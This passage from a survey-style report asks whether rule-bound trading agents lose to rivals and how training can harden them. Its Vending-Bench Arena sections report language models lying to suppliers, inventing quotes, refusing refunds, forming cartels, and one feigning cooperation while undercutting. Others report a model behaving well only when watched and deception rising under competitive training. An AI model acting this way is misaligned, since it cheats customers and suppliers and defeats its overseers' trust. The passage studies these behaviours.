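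Memory may have helped the agents cooperate, since each could infer something from past prices about how fast the other was selling. But the reward formula in the paper penalises large trades a second time. Even without cooperating, two sellers that maximised this reward would each have costs of about 13.3, which is below the benchmark. Some of the improvement may therefore come from agents learning their task better.

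A seller capped at ten units per period has to behave like a perfect cooperator. If its rival is patient too, both pay 13.00 and the cap doesn't raise the seller's cost. But the capped seller can't speed up when its rival does, so it can't make a threat that might have kept the rival patient. In the same model, a rival that best-responds sells about 24 units in the first period and finishes two periods early. The rival's cost falls to 11.68, and the capped seller's rises to 15.40, more than it would pay if both were free to rush.

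A learning rival might not find this policy. In another test, Koulouris and Campajola fixed one seller's schedule and trained the other, which had to choose its whole schedule in advance and paid only for its own temporary effect on the price. The learner copied the fixed schedule almost exactly. If the price settings matched those in the main experiments, it could have cut its costs by about 4% by selling faster, so it failed to exploit a completely predictable opponent.

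Market makers can collude by keeping a wide gap between their buying and selling prices, so that customers pay more. Wang, Ventre and Polukarov found no sign of this, and suggest that the agents could not collude because their trades did not affect the market price. The training method also left little opportunity for collusion, since each new agent learned against a competitor that had already stopped learning.

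A market maker with a duty to quote narrow prices could benefit when its rivals kept theirs wide. In the same simulations, an agent that quoted about 2.1 away from the market price took 63% of the trades when its rival quoted 2.5 away, and earned 275. Against a copy of itself, it earned about 220. But when the hostile market maker targeted it with quotes only 1.5 away, its profit fell to 105. A duty to quote narrow prices is therefore profitable as long as rivals accept losing business. If they start a price war, the bound agent can't protect its profit on each trade by widening its quotes beyond the limit.

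## Whether rule-breakers win in markets run by language models

Most of the agents in the experiments on spoofing, apples and market making learned everything about their market from rewards. Language models already have a great deal of knowledge when they start, including what a cartel is and why it is illegal. When researchers put them in charge of simulated businesses, some lie to suppliers, fix prices and refuse refunds, while others mostly behave well. These results look like a direct test of whether rule-breakers win.

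They are weaker evidence than that, partly because no shield holds these models to a rule. Their restraint comes from training or instructions and sometimes fails partway through a task, so a rival can't rely on it as it could on a 10% cap. The models also differ in skill, so an honest model that loses to a dishonest one may just be worse at running a business.

### Vending machines at the same location

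*Vending-Bench 2*, a test of this kind run by the San Francisco startup Andon Labs, gives a model $500, a vending machine and one simulated year to make as much money as it can. The model must find suppliers, negotiate with them, set prices and answer customers.

In Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version of Vending-Bench, several models run vending machines at the same location. TechFeed, a Japanese news site, explains that they can email each other, trade goods and send money. The models know that their rivals are AIs, but each uses a human name, so they don't know which models they are competing against. They can also report each other to management, but management never acts.

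The instructions tell each model to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. A model that pays refunds or refuses to collude is therefore following its developer's training, not a rule of the game. Customers nearly always buy from the cheapest machine, so a one-cent price cut can win most sales.

### From Opus 4.6 to Fable 5

In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to show that misconduct pays. According to Claude World, a fan site, it recruited all three of its rivals into a price cartel. It also falsely told a supplier that it was a loyal customer buying more than 500 units a month, and got a 40% price cut. When a rival ran out of stock, Opus 4.6 sold it goods at a high markup. Futurism reported that in the solo version Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro made less than $5,500.

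Opus 4.6 profited by selling to the rival, which had to buy because it had run out of stock. This resembles predatory trading, except that no rule forced the rival to buy.

In the next contest, however, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made more money than Claude Opus 4.7 while behaving more honestly. GPT-5.5 quoted only real prices when bargaining with suppliers, whereas Opus 4.7 invented quotes. Both models received hundreds of refund requests for faulty goods, and GPT-5.5 paid all of them while Opus 4.7 paid none. But GPT-5.5 also broke the rules by taking part in some price cartels.

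In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found less price-fixing by Opus 4.8 than by other recent Claude models and none of their deception, but Opus 4.8 lost in the Arena to both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. It sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It often left its machine mostly empty. It also priced Coke well above its competitors and did not lower the price even when sales stopped.

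Anthropic's system card (the safety report published with the model) lists weak robustness against adversarial agents among the model's failings. That weakness is consistent with the scams, but it doesn't explain the empty machine or the expensive Coke. Honesty doesn't explain the scams, because a model can tell the truth without accepting every claim it receives.

Another test suggests that much of the problem was skill. Opus 4.8 made much more money when Andon Labs lowered the amount of reasoning it did before acting, though still less than Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 had the same ethical training at both settings. Long reasoning may fill the model's working memory, so that it has to summarise its notes more often and forgets details.

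Honesty may still have cost Opus 4.8 money in negotiations, where it accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 obtained. Opus 4.7's invented quotes could explain some of that difference, but Andon Labs gives no figure for how much. GPT-5.5 beat both models without inventing quotes.

Claude Fable 5, tested in June, behaved worse than Opus 4.8 and also finished behind it. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Fable 5 was the only model to start a price cartel in five Arena games. Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations to join. GPT-5.5 never did, and it also finished ahead of Fable 5.

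Fable 5's restraint varied even within a single game. In one game, it wrote that price-fixing was unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later considered proposing it as "market stabilization". When Opus 4.8 refused to do something unethical, the reason usually seemed to be the risk of punishment. A model that behaves well for that reason might stop if it concluded that nobody was watching.

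In other business simulations, Andon Labs found that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap this large would appear about one time in ten even if both models were equally likely to form cartels.

Refusing to join a cartel can be profitable. If two sellers agree to charge more, a third that is barred from colluding can still undercut them and take most of their customers. GPT-5.5 could do this whenever Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 colluded. A ban on collusion reduces an agent's profit most when its rivals would have kept a deal with it.

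### Opus 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3

Rivals in the Arena often broke their deals. In a July game between Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, all three bought drinks at $1.50. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

Suppose customers buy 30 drinks a day and always choose the cheapest. If all three machines charge $2.15, each sells ten drinks and makes a profit of $6.50. If Sol cuts its price to $2.14, it sells all 30 and makes $19.20, while the other two make nothing for as long as they keep to the agreed price.

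This is the closest the Arena comes to exploitation of a rule-keeper, because Sol could profit only if the others bound themselves not to cut prices. But nothing enforced the agreement, and Opus 5 soon cut its prices too. The promise would also be illegal in the real world, so a trader that had to comply with the law could not have made it.

TechFeed reports a longer betrayal, in which Opus 5 dropped an agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't tell it for a week, while both of Kimi K3's rivals undercut it. Kimi K3 finished the year with about $3,200 and Opus 5 with about $7,000, but one bad week can't explain that gap. Opus 5 earned about $125 a week on average. Even if Kimi K3 had been earning that much and lost all of it that week, the betrayal would account for only about $125 of the $3,800 difference.

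TechFeed reports that Sol came first with about $7,400 and Opus 5 came second. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) also reports that Sol won, but gives $11,182 as Opus 5's average balance in the competition. Andon Labs lists that figure as Opus 5's score when it ran a machine alone.

Opus 5 broke 11 truces over the whole series, while Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 beat one of these rivals and lost to the other. In its internal notes from one truce, it described a plan to appear cooperative while still cutting prices on its most profitable products. It also offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

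Opus 5 also gained little by refusing refunds. TechRepublic reports that over six Arena games, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 (about $1.40 a game) and Sol paid $655 (about $109 a game). If Opus 5 owed its customers as much as Sol did, refusing to pay saved it about $108 a game, or 1.5% of its final balance. Paying would have left it about $500 behind Sol instead of $400.

### Skill or misconduct?

The September round was the first in which a GPT model lied to suppliers. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model, GPT-6 Sol, also kept goods it had not paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. It won the round, taking three of the four games. Grok 4.7, made by xAI, misbehaved in more ways than either rival and finished last, though only $164 behind Claude Opus 5.5. None of the three models colluded.

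In all five contests from GPT-5.5's onward, an OpenAI model finished ahead of the newest Claude model. GPT-5.5 behaved much better than Claude, while GPT-6 Sol itself lied to suppliers. General skill at the task could explain this pattern even if ethics had no effect.

Solo scores give a rough idea of each model's skill, because no rival can undercut a model that runs its machine alone. The table compares these scores with the Arena results.

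| Model | Balance alone | Balance in the Arena | Arena balance as a share of solo balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 | 63% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | 73% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | 88% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | 75% |

Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, and its balance there was 63% of its solo balance. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about 30 times and rejected it every time, and its Arena balance was 88% of its solo balance. These results suggest that refusing to collude is not a serious handicap.

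This comparison is limited because the two models faced different rivals and Opus 5.5 played only four games. Solo scores also include profits from misconduct, since a model playing alone can still lie to suppliers and ignore refund requests.

Those lies can be profitable. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda when it told another supplier that it paid $1.00. The new supplier matched the invented price, which saved 26% on every can. Yet GPT-6 Astra had the highest solo score in September, $15,515, and Andon Labs never saw it lie. A model can therefore do very well without lying, although Astra might have earned more if it had lied.

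The supplier lost money because of Opus 5.5's lie, just as customers lost money because of refused refunds and cartel prices. An honest rival whose costs stayed the same would lose money only if the liar used its savings to undercut it. This kind of misconduct can raise a model's profit, and even its rank, without exploiting anyone's compliance with the rules. Broken truces and conditional wholesale deals targeted rivals, but the published results don't show how much of the rivals' losses came from these tactics and how much from ordinary competition.

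### MemeEconomy

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) compared the profit from harmful and harmless choices more directly. Language models acted as investors in internet memes. In each round, a model read a news article and a forum discussion about a viral event, then chose a meme and a community to post it in. The model earned karma, a score based on upvotes.

Some memes were harmful, such as those that mocked an ethnic group or presented false claims about a public figure as fact. The models were told that moderators might remove harmful posts. Ten models also played a tournament with access to one another's scores.

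Models that chose fewer harmful memes generally finished higher. Sakib and colleagues report a correlation of +0.55 between restraint and performance, but the final scores they list give about +0.88. The three models with the fewest harmful choices took the top three places, and the two Gemma models, which chose harmful memes about 90% of the time, came last.

The Gemma models also understood the events less well. In solo tests without extra pressure, their reasoning scored about 57% for how closely it matched the source material, compared with 72% for GPT-5.1. One Gemma model's account of an event had nothing in common with the article it had read. A model that misunderstands the news will probably choose worse memes and communities, regardless of its ethics.

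To reduce this problem, Sakib and colleagues replaced the result of every harmful choice with the same model's average result from harmless jokes. With this change, nine of the ten models would have scored higher. The last-placed model, Gemma3-27B, would have gained 25,048 karma, enough to close about 60% of its gap with the winner. But it chose harmful memes 92% of the time, so its average for harmless jokes comes from very few rounds.

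### A market designed to punish harm

Restraint won in MemeEconomy largely because of how its designers set the payoffs. A meme with a base value of b earns 6b when a model posts it in the right community. If moderators remove a harmful meme, the model earns nothing from it and pays a penalty of 4b. At the removal rate of 30%, the expected value of a harmful meme is

0.7 × 6b − 0.3 × 4b = 3b,

half of what a harmless joke with the same base value earns. Harmful memes tended to have higher base values, but not by nearly enough to make up for this.

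The next table shows how the removal rate affects the best choice of each kind, averaged over 98 events. The first row extends the formula to a market without removals.

| Chance of removal | Best harmful meme | Best harmless joke | Events where harm paid less |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 5,710 | 5,425 | 39 of 98 |
| 10% | 4,756 | 5,425 | 70 of 98 |
| 20% | 3,805 | 5,425 | 98 of 98 |
| 30% | 2,854 | 5,425 | 98 of 98 |
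| 50% | 951 | 5,425 | 98 of 98 |

Without moderation, the best harmful meme would earn about 5% more than the best harmless one. On average, harm is no longer profitable once the removal rate passes about 3%. MemeEconomy is therefore a market where an effective regulator has already made rule-breaking unprofitable. This fits the earlier condition that misconduct is profitable only if the gain exceeds the expected fine. Its results are weak evidence about markets where detection is rare.

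The models misjudged their own interests. After a round in which moderators removed a post, models chose harmful memes 63% of the time, compared with 35% after a round without a removal. Part of this gap arises because models that favour harmful memes have more posts removed. But when a separate test raised the removal rate to 50%, models did not choose harmful memes less often, even though those choices earned an average of 504 karma and other choices earned 3,076. Agents this slow to learn from their own losses might also be slow to discover a rival's compliance rule.

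When Sakib and colleagues told three language models that they would be eliminated if they missed a karma target, harmful choices rose from 29.6% to 38.8%. Neither a higher target without the threat of elimination nor an instruction to pursue karma aggressively had a clear effect. A competitor that pushed a language-model agent close to failure might therefore provoke it into breaking its rules, but could not do this to an agent behind a shield.

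The tournament could not have revealed exploitation. The models competed for rank, but they affected each other's karma only through a penalty when several posted to the same community in the same round. No model could profit from knowing that another avoided harmful memes, except perhaps by choosing a less crowded community.

### Training to win customers

The models in these contests didn't train against their rivals. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied how such training affects honesty. They had language models compete for the approval of simulated audiences by writing sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, then trained the models on the audiences' feedback.

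The models became more successful but less honest, even though they were instructed to stay truthful. In the sales task, sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. In the election task, vote share rose by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation nearly tripled.

When two sellers compete for one customer, one can take the sale from the other by lying. An honest seller could therefore lose business to a rival trained in this way simply because the rival's sales pitch is better, even if the rival never learned anything about the honest seller or found a weakness in its rule.

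The figures also don't show how much of the extra business came from deception, because training may have made the pitches clearer or more appealing too. Researchers could test this by training a second copy of the model on the same feedback, with a filter blocking every deceptive pitch, and comparing the two copies' sales.

### The same model, with and without the rule

Vending-Bench Arena lacks a similar comparison. It pits different companies' models against each other, so the models differ in skill as well as conduct. A better test would run the same model against the same rivals in two sets of games. In only one set, a filter would stop the model from inventing quotes, joining price agreements or withholding refunds.

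The difference in average balance between the two versions would be the total cost of the rule against those rivals. To separate the direct cost from the response loss, the experimenter could rerun both versions against rivals that repeat prices from earlier games and so can't react.

Nandi and colleagues did test the same trading models with and without controls, but not against learning rivals that could profit from the controls.

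Even in the Arena, rivals adapt only by reading messages and watching prices during a simulated year. The protocol for testing learning rivals requires them to train against one opponent for thousands of games, which the Arena's rivals don't do.

The experiment would also need more games. Suppose a model's final balance varies by about $2,000 from game to game. With six games for each version, the difference between their averages would have a standard error of about $1,150, so even a rule that cost $1,000 a year might appear to help. With 32 games each, the standard error would fall to $500. GPT-6 Sol costs $104 a year to run alone, so the 64 games would cost about $6,700 for the tested model, plus the cost of running its rivals.

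## Whether training can harden a rule-bound agent

If a firm's agent loses money to rivals that have learned its habits, the firm may be unable to change the agent's rules, but it can change how the agent learns. Developers can add randomness to its choices, train it against opponents built to exploit it, pick a learning method with better guarantees, or teach it to retaliate. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from agents that had no compliance rule, including programs that play Go. This evidence suggests that training can make exploitation harder but seldom rules it out.

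### Randomising within the rule

Suppose an agent playing matching pennies must show heads 70% of the time and does so in a fixed pattern of seven heads and then three tails. A rival that learns the pattern wins every round, so the agent loses 1 per round. If the agent instead chooses at random each round, with a 70% chance of heads, its average loss drops to 0.4 per round, as in the earlier example.

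Randomising therefore reduces the agent's loss by 0.6 a round, but no training can prevent the 0.4 loss caused by the rule itself. A rival that always shows tails isn't predicting anything, so the order of the agent's choices doesn't affect the rival's result.

The seller with 100,000 shares has more room to vary its orders. It needs to sell about 256 shares a minute and may sell up to 500 when the market trades 5,000. It could choose each minute's order at random between 156 and 356 shares. If costs grow with the square of the order size, as in the earlier model of a volume cap, this would raise the cost of selling by about 5%, and choosing between 12 and 500 shares would raise it by about 30%. The seller could also start at a random time, as late as 190 minutes into the day.

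A tight cap leaves the seller no room to vary its order sizes. Under a 5% cap, it couldn't finish even by selling the maximum of 250 shares every minute. A seller that has fallen behind under a looser cap has the same problem. Random order sizes also hide only the size of the next order, so a rival that knows how many shares are left still knows that the seller will keep selling.

Developers can remove the protection by accident. They often switch off an agent's randomness after training, so it always takes its most likely action. An agent that had learned to show heads 55% of the time would then show heads every time.

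### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer builds attackers and teaches the agent to cope with them:

1. Train the agent with its shield on, in an ordinary market.
2. Freeze the agent and train a rival to profit from it.
3. Freeze the rival and retrain the agent against it, mixing in ordinary trading so that the agent doesn't forget its main job.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until new rivals gain little.

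The shield has to stay on because a good policy can become a bad one when it loses some of its actions. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested this in versions of Leduc poker, with an adversary that removed some of a trained agent's legal moves just before the agent chose. In the largest version, the agent lost 3.00 a hand, 4.8 times as much as when moves were removed at random. Even an equilibrium policy for the full game doesn't protect the agent unless the developer recomputes it for the reduced game. Rivals that can shrink a seller's cap by trading less have a weaker form of this power, so the agent should also train with a cap that changes.

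*Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Spooner and Savani, 2020) gave an early demonstration in finance. The agent quoted a buying price and a selling price at each of 200 steps. An adversary controlled the price trend, how often orders arrived, and how quickly trading fell off as the quotes moved away from the market price. The adversary's reward was the negative of the agent's. The adversary could see the agent's inventory and learned to push the price down when the agent held shares and up when the agent owed them.

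The table shows how agents with different training did in the same fixed market, with no adversary. The last column is average wealth divided by its standard deviation.

| Training | Average final wealth | Standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed market | 67.0 | 12.0 | 5.57 |
| Random market conditions | 66.7 | 11.8 | 5.65 |
| Adversary controlling all three conditions | 65.1 | 6.7 | 9.78 |
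| Fixed market, with a penalty for holding shares | 63.4 | 6.8 | 9.36 |

Training against the adversary made the agent's results much steadier but reduced its wealth by about 3%. A simple penalty for holding shares achieved nearly the same ratio without an adversary. An adversary that controlled only the arrival of orders didn't help, apparently because it couldn't exploit the agent's weakness, holding a large inventory when the price moved.

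Spooner and Savani's agent always had to quote on both sides of the market, a common duty for market makers. In *Robust Market Making*, Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2023) repeated the experiment and then lifted this duty. Without an inventory penalty, adversarial training cut the agent's average return from 66.8 to 57.7 and its standard deviation from 11.3 to 3.5. Agents that were free to stop quoting, or to quote on one side only, had almost the same returns and still quoted both sides more than 99% of the time. The duty therefore cost the hardened agent almost nothing. It might cost more in a harsher market, because these agents traded only one unit at a time and so took little risk in any single step.

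The adversary in these experiments sets market conditions rather than trading and doesn't need to make a profit, so surviving it doesn't prove that an agent could withstand a competitor. In their later study of competing market makers, Wang and colleagues trained an agent in a market where an adversary controlled volatility and order flow. That agent then lost more than half its profit to a hostile market maker. Its training had probably not been very hostile, since the adversary had learned to hurt a simple benchmark program instead of the agent, and the agent earned more in the adversary's market (626) than in a fixed one (506).

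*A Review of Reinforcement Learning in Financial Applications* (2024) describes a more powerful adversary that directly shifts the agent's quotes. In *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact*, Yang and Xu (2026) built a market where trades come in bursts and move the price. They compared agents by their average result in the worst 10% of cases. Their version of Spooner and Savani's method beat training on random conditions in only 9 of 19 test markets. This version was weaker than the original, however, because its adversary chose the conditions once per session instead of at every step.

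Yang and Xu's own agent, which had a memory and faced an adversary with more controls, beat the earlier method in all 19 markets and beat random training in 18 of them. They didn't test an agent that had the memory but no adversary, so the memory alone might explain the improvement. None of their agents seems to have finished learning. The best one earned 27 in the standard market, where Spooner and Savani's earned about 65 with the same settings. Differences between the methods may therefore partly reflect how fast each one learns.

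*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) tested attackers in a coin-collecting game that isn't zero-sum. Attackers trained only to hurt the agent refused to collect coins, so every agent scored zero against them and could learn nothing useful. Attackers limited to behaviour that makes sense for a reward-seeking player found a real flaw. One agent relied on both players moving around each other clockwise, and its score fell from 240 to 4.6 when the other player went counterclockwise. Similarly, training a trading agent against rivals trained for their own profit is more likely to expose weaknesses that real competitors would use than training it against rivals trained only to hurt it.

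### Training against a population

An agent that trains only against its latest rival can cycle between strategies without settling on one. Suppose an agent in matching pennies wins when the coins match, but must show heads at least 40% of the time. If its current rival always shows tails, the agent does best by showing heads only 40% of the time. The next rival sees mostly tails and always shows heads. The agent responds by always showing heads, and the following rival goes back to tails. The agent could protect itself completely by showing heads half the time, but it never settles on that strategy.

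Policy-space response oracles, a method introduced by Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), avoid this by keeping every earlier policy. For a rule-bound agent, the loop is:

```
agents = [a policy trained with the shield on]
rivals = [a policy trained for its own profit]

repeat:
    for each agent policy a and each rival policy r:
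        play a against r many times
        record the average payoff of each

    find an equilibrium of this table of payoffs
        (it gives every policy a probability)

    new_agent = best response to the mix of rivals, shield on
    new_rival = best response to the mix of agents, for profit

    stop if neither earns more than its equilibrium payoff
    add new_agent to agents and new_rival to rivals

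return the agent policies and their probabilities
```

In the 40% game, suppose the agent and the rival both start by always showing heads. The loop soon adds a rival policy that always shows tails and an agent policy that shows heads 40% of the time. The equilibrium of the resulting table uses the agent's all-heads policy one time in six and its 40% policy the other five. Overall, the agent shows heads exactly half the time, and no rival can exploit it.

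Under the 70% rule, the same loop adds a policy with 70% heads and then stops. The agent's equilibrium payoff is −0.4, and no rival can push it lower. From this result, a firm would know that more training was pointless and that any further improvement would require changing the rule.

The method needs a lot of computation in a real market. With 20 policies on each side, the developer has to estimate 400 payoffs, and each new policy needs a full training run. The loop also stops too early if the training method can't find the best response, so it can miss the same weaknesses as any other attack that uses that training method. The method's guarantee is clearest in two-player zero-sum games. In other games, the table may have several equilibria, and rivals in the real market may not be playing the one the developer chose.

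The firm also has to use the mix as intended. If it draws one policy each morning and keeps it all day, rivals may work out by noon which one they face. The rivals in training should therefore also be able to observe the agent's trades and adapt during the day.

### Choosing a learning algorithm

These methods produce an agent that stops learning before it trades. An agent that keeps learning can adjust when rivals start to exploit it, and some learning algorithms come with a guarantee. Regret is the amount by which the agent's total payoff falls short of what its best single action would have earned against the same moves by the rival:

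Regret = max over a of Σₜ u(a, bₜ) − Σₜ u(aₜ, bₜ),

where aₜ and bₜ are the actions of the agent and the rival in round t, and u is the agent's payoff. A no-regret algorithm makes the average regret per round shrink towards zero. For a rule-bound agent, a ranges only over the actions that the rule allows.

In a two-player zero-sum game, a no-regret agent's average payoff is eventually at least the best it could guarantee under its rule. In other games, a rival can still manipulate it. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies a large class of algorithms that favour whichever actions have paid best on average so far. This class includes multiplicative weights, a standard no-regret method. The paper proves that in some games a rival can earn more against such a learner than by committing to a strategy and letting the learner best-respond.

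A small game shows how. Each cell gives the agent's payoff and then the rival's.

| | Agent plays Left | Agent plays Middle | Agent plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rival plays Up** | 0.1, 0 | −1, −2 | 0, −2 |
| **Rival plays Down** | −1, 0 | 1, −2 | 0, 2 |

Suppose the rival plays Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500. The agent learns to play Left, and after the switch it takes about 50 rounds for Left's total to fall below zero. Middle's total is still about −450 then because of the early rounds, so the agent moves to Right and stays there for the last 450 rounds. The rival earns 2 in each of these, which averages 0.9 a round over the whole game. It could have earned at most 0 by committing to a single mix of Up and Down.

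The agent ends with a total of 0, the same as if it had always played Middle or always played Right. It therefore has no regret, although playing Middle instead of Right in the last 450 rounds would have earned it 450 more.

Swap regret, the idea behind the "calibrated regret" test for pricing programs, measures this kind of mistake. It is the amount the agent would have gained by consistently replacing each action with another, such as playing Middle every time it played Right. Deng, Schneider and Sivan proved that if the agent's swap regret per round shrinks to zero, the rival can't do noticeably better in the long run than it would by committing to a strategy first.

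A rule can weaken this guarantee. In the earlier example of two firms that compete on quantity, a rival that commits first can earn at most 1,012.5 against an unconstrained firm 1. If a rule caps firm 1 at 20 units, the rival can earn 1,225. An algorithm without swap regret would keep the rival from earning more than these amounts, but it couldn't reduce the 1,225 to 1,012.5.

The guarantee also limits the rival's profit without protecting the agent's. If the rival commits to 45 units, an unconstrained firm 1 with no swap regret learns to cut its own output, because that is its best response, and loses almost half its profit. To resist, it would have to accept a loss for a while so that the rival learned not to commit to such high output.

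### Retaliating within the rules

In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) built an agent that extends tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, to games where cooperating takes a long series of actions.

The agent first learns two policies by playing against itself. One maximises the two players' combined reward, and the other maximises only the agent's own. During a game, it starts with the cooperative policy and adds up how much its partner has gained by not cooperating. It estimates each gain by simulating the rest of the game twice, once with the partner's actual move and once with the cooperative one. When the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the selfish policy until the partner has lost more than it gained, and then cooperates again. For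 example, if a partner gained 10 by cheating and lost 3 in each round of punishment, four rounds would be enough.

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that a rational partner does best by cooperating with this agent if the possible punishment is severe enough compared with the gain from cheating. They tested the agent in Coins, a game in which two players collect coloured coins on a small grid. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2.

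| Agent's strategy | Payoff when paired with itself | Change in its payoff against a selfish partner, compared with playing selfishly | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of playing selfishly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always selfish | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Cooperate, punish and forgive | 63 | −16 | 33 |

The retaliating agent still lost something to a selfish partner, because it punished only after being cheated and kept returning to cooperation. When Lerer and Peysakhovich let the partner learn, it learned to exploit the agent that always cooperated but to cooperate with the one that retaliated. They could show this only in Coins, because training was unstable in their other game, a version of Pong.

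A rule-bound agent's punishment of a rival has to be legal as well as effective. A seller with a cap on its selling rate can't threaten to sell faster, but a market maker with a duty to quote narrow spreads can narrow them further and take the rival's customers. Punishment is harder on anonymous exchanges, as boycotts are, because it would fall on everyone and give a single rival little reason to change.

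Retaliation can also work too well. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small language models to set prices for one of two competing firms. One scripted rival copied the model's last price. Another, called a cheater, undercut the monopoly price by 10% to 25% in about half of all periods, unless a costly price war deterred it. A firm that wants to harden its pricing agent might well train it against a rival like the cheater.

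Tran and Yu then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. Models from both kinds of training could end up charging about twice their cost and earning about 1.5 times the competitive profit. To find out what kept prices high, Tran and Yu cloned the market and forced one firm in the clone to cut its price by 10%. Models that had trained against the copying rival did nothing, so the cut was profitable. In four of nine training runs, models that had trained against the cheater had learned, without being asked, to enforce a cartel by matching the cut in full, which made it unprofitable.

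The enforcement was weak. Price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable, and in two of the nine runs the copies undercut each other in a price war. Tran and Yu note that competition law targets agreements between people and may not cover agents that reach this outcome without an agreement. A firm's own compliance rules might still forbid it. A shield that checked each price separately wouldn't help, since matching a competitor's price is normally legal.

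The same experiments show that adversarial training has a limit, because an attacker can expose a weakness without the agent ever trying the right defence. A price war would have earned the models more than matching the cheater's cuts, but no language model learned to start one by itself. In the nine main runs, each model tried it only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses, too rarely to learn that it earned more. When Tran and Yu forced a price war into one response in ten, the model learned the tactic in all four runs. But in three of them it used the tactic only in situations like those where they had forced it.

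### What happened to the Go programs

Go programs are a demanding test of hardening because they play far better than almost any human and their developers know exactly which attack to stop. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) showed that a specially trained attacker could beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captures the ring. It wins 97% of its games against one 2022 version but loses to amateur humans, who easily see the danger. A human expert learned the attack and used it to beat several top programs.

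Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already tried one of them, starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions typical of the attack. The improved program never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then retrained the attacker, which won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions before each move. They also found an unrelated trick that led an earlier version to give away two stones for no reason and lose a much larger group as a result.

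Tseng and colleagues next tried nine rounds of adversarial training, in which the program played 18% of its practice games against the latest attacker. The final program beat all the earlier attackers nearly every time. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computing power as the program, still won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions a move. It won only 4% when the program examined 4,096 positions, but the attacker from the ninth round won 42% even at 65,536 positions.

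They also replaced the program's neural network with a different type, a vision transformer, in case the old design had caused the blind spot. A retrained attacker won 78% of its games against the new version.

Most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring. The programs had learned to recognise the examples in their training but not the general idea, which humans pick up quickly. Similarly, a trading agent trained against rivals that sell one minute before it does might still lose to one that sells three minutes before.

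The Go attackers could query the program's network about any position and play as many practice games as their computing budget allowed. A rival in a market sees only prices and trades, and may need months to collect enough data. Making attacks harder, as the nine rounds did, could therefore protect a trading firm better than it protected KataGo. But Go has fixed rules and only two players, while a market gives attackers more ways to surprise an agent.

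Tseng and colleagues suggest population training and defences that update while attackers are still learning, but they didn't test either. No complete defence seems to have appeared since. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost his first game against KataGo and won the next two (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026). Shin had a two-stone head start and doesn't appear to have used the ring attack, so the match is little evidence of whether newer versions are still vulnerable to it.

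### Hardened, or fitted to its training rivals?

An agent's results against the rivals it trained with are poor evidence that it is hard to exploit. The Go program from the nine rounds would have easily passed a test against its own training rivals. The firm should test the hardened agent against new attackers, using the earlier protocol for learning rivals.

The attackers' settings also need retuning. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026), which doesn't study markets, trained agents with six different defences and tried 432 versions of one attack on each. The most damaging versions were mostly different for each defence. An attack tuned on the old agent might therefore fail against the new one simply because its settings no longer suit the target.

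Testing in unfamiliar markets also matters. Yang and Xu found that agents could be close to an equilibrium in the game they had trained on and still do badly when market conditions changed.

The hardened agent also has to be bound by the same rules as before. If a developer uses penalties instead of a shield, the agent may learn that breaking the rule is the best way to escape an attacker. Even a shield can miss some violations. Placing and cancelling orders is a good way to confuse rivals that trade ahead of one's orders, so an agent under pressure to be unpredictable could drift into spoofing one legal action at a time, as Byrd's trader did. The firm should compare the agent's cancellations and rejected orders before and after hardening, and look closely at any increase.

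Finally, a report on hardening should include the agent's ordinary profit. The table gives invented selling costs, in basis points, for a capped seller and three attempts to harden it.

| Seller | Against the original rivals | Against its training attackers | Against new attackers | Response loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
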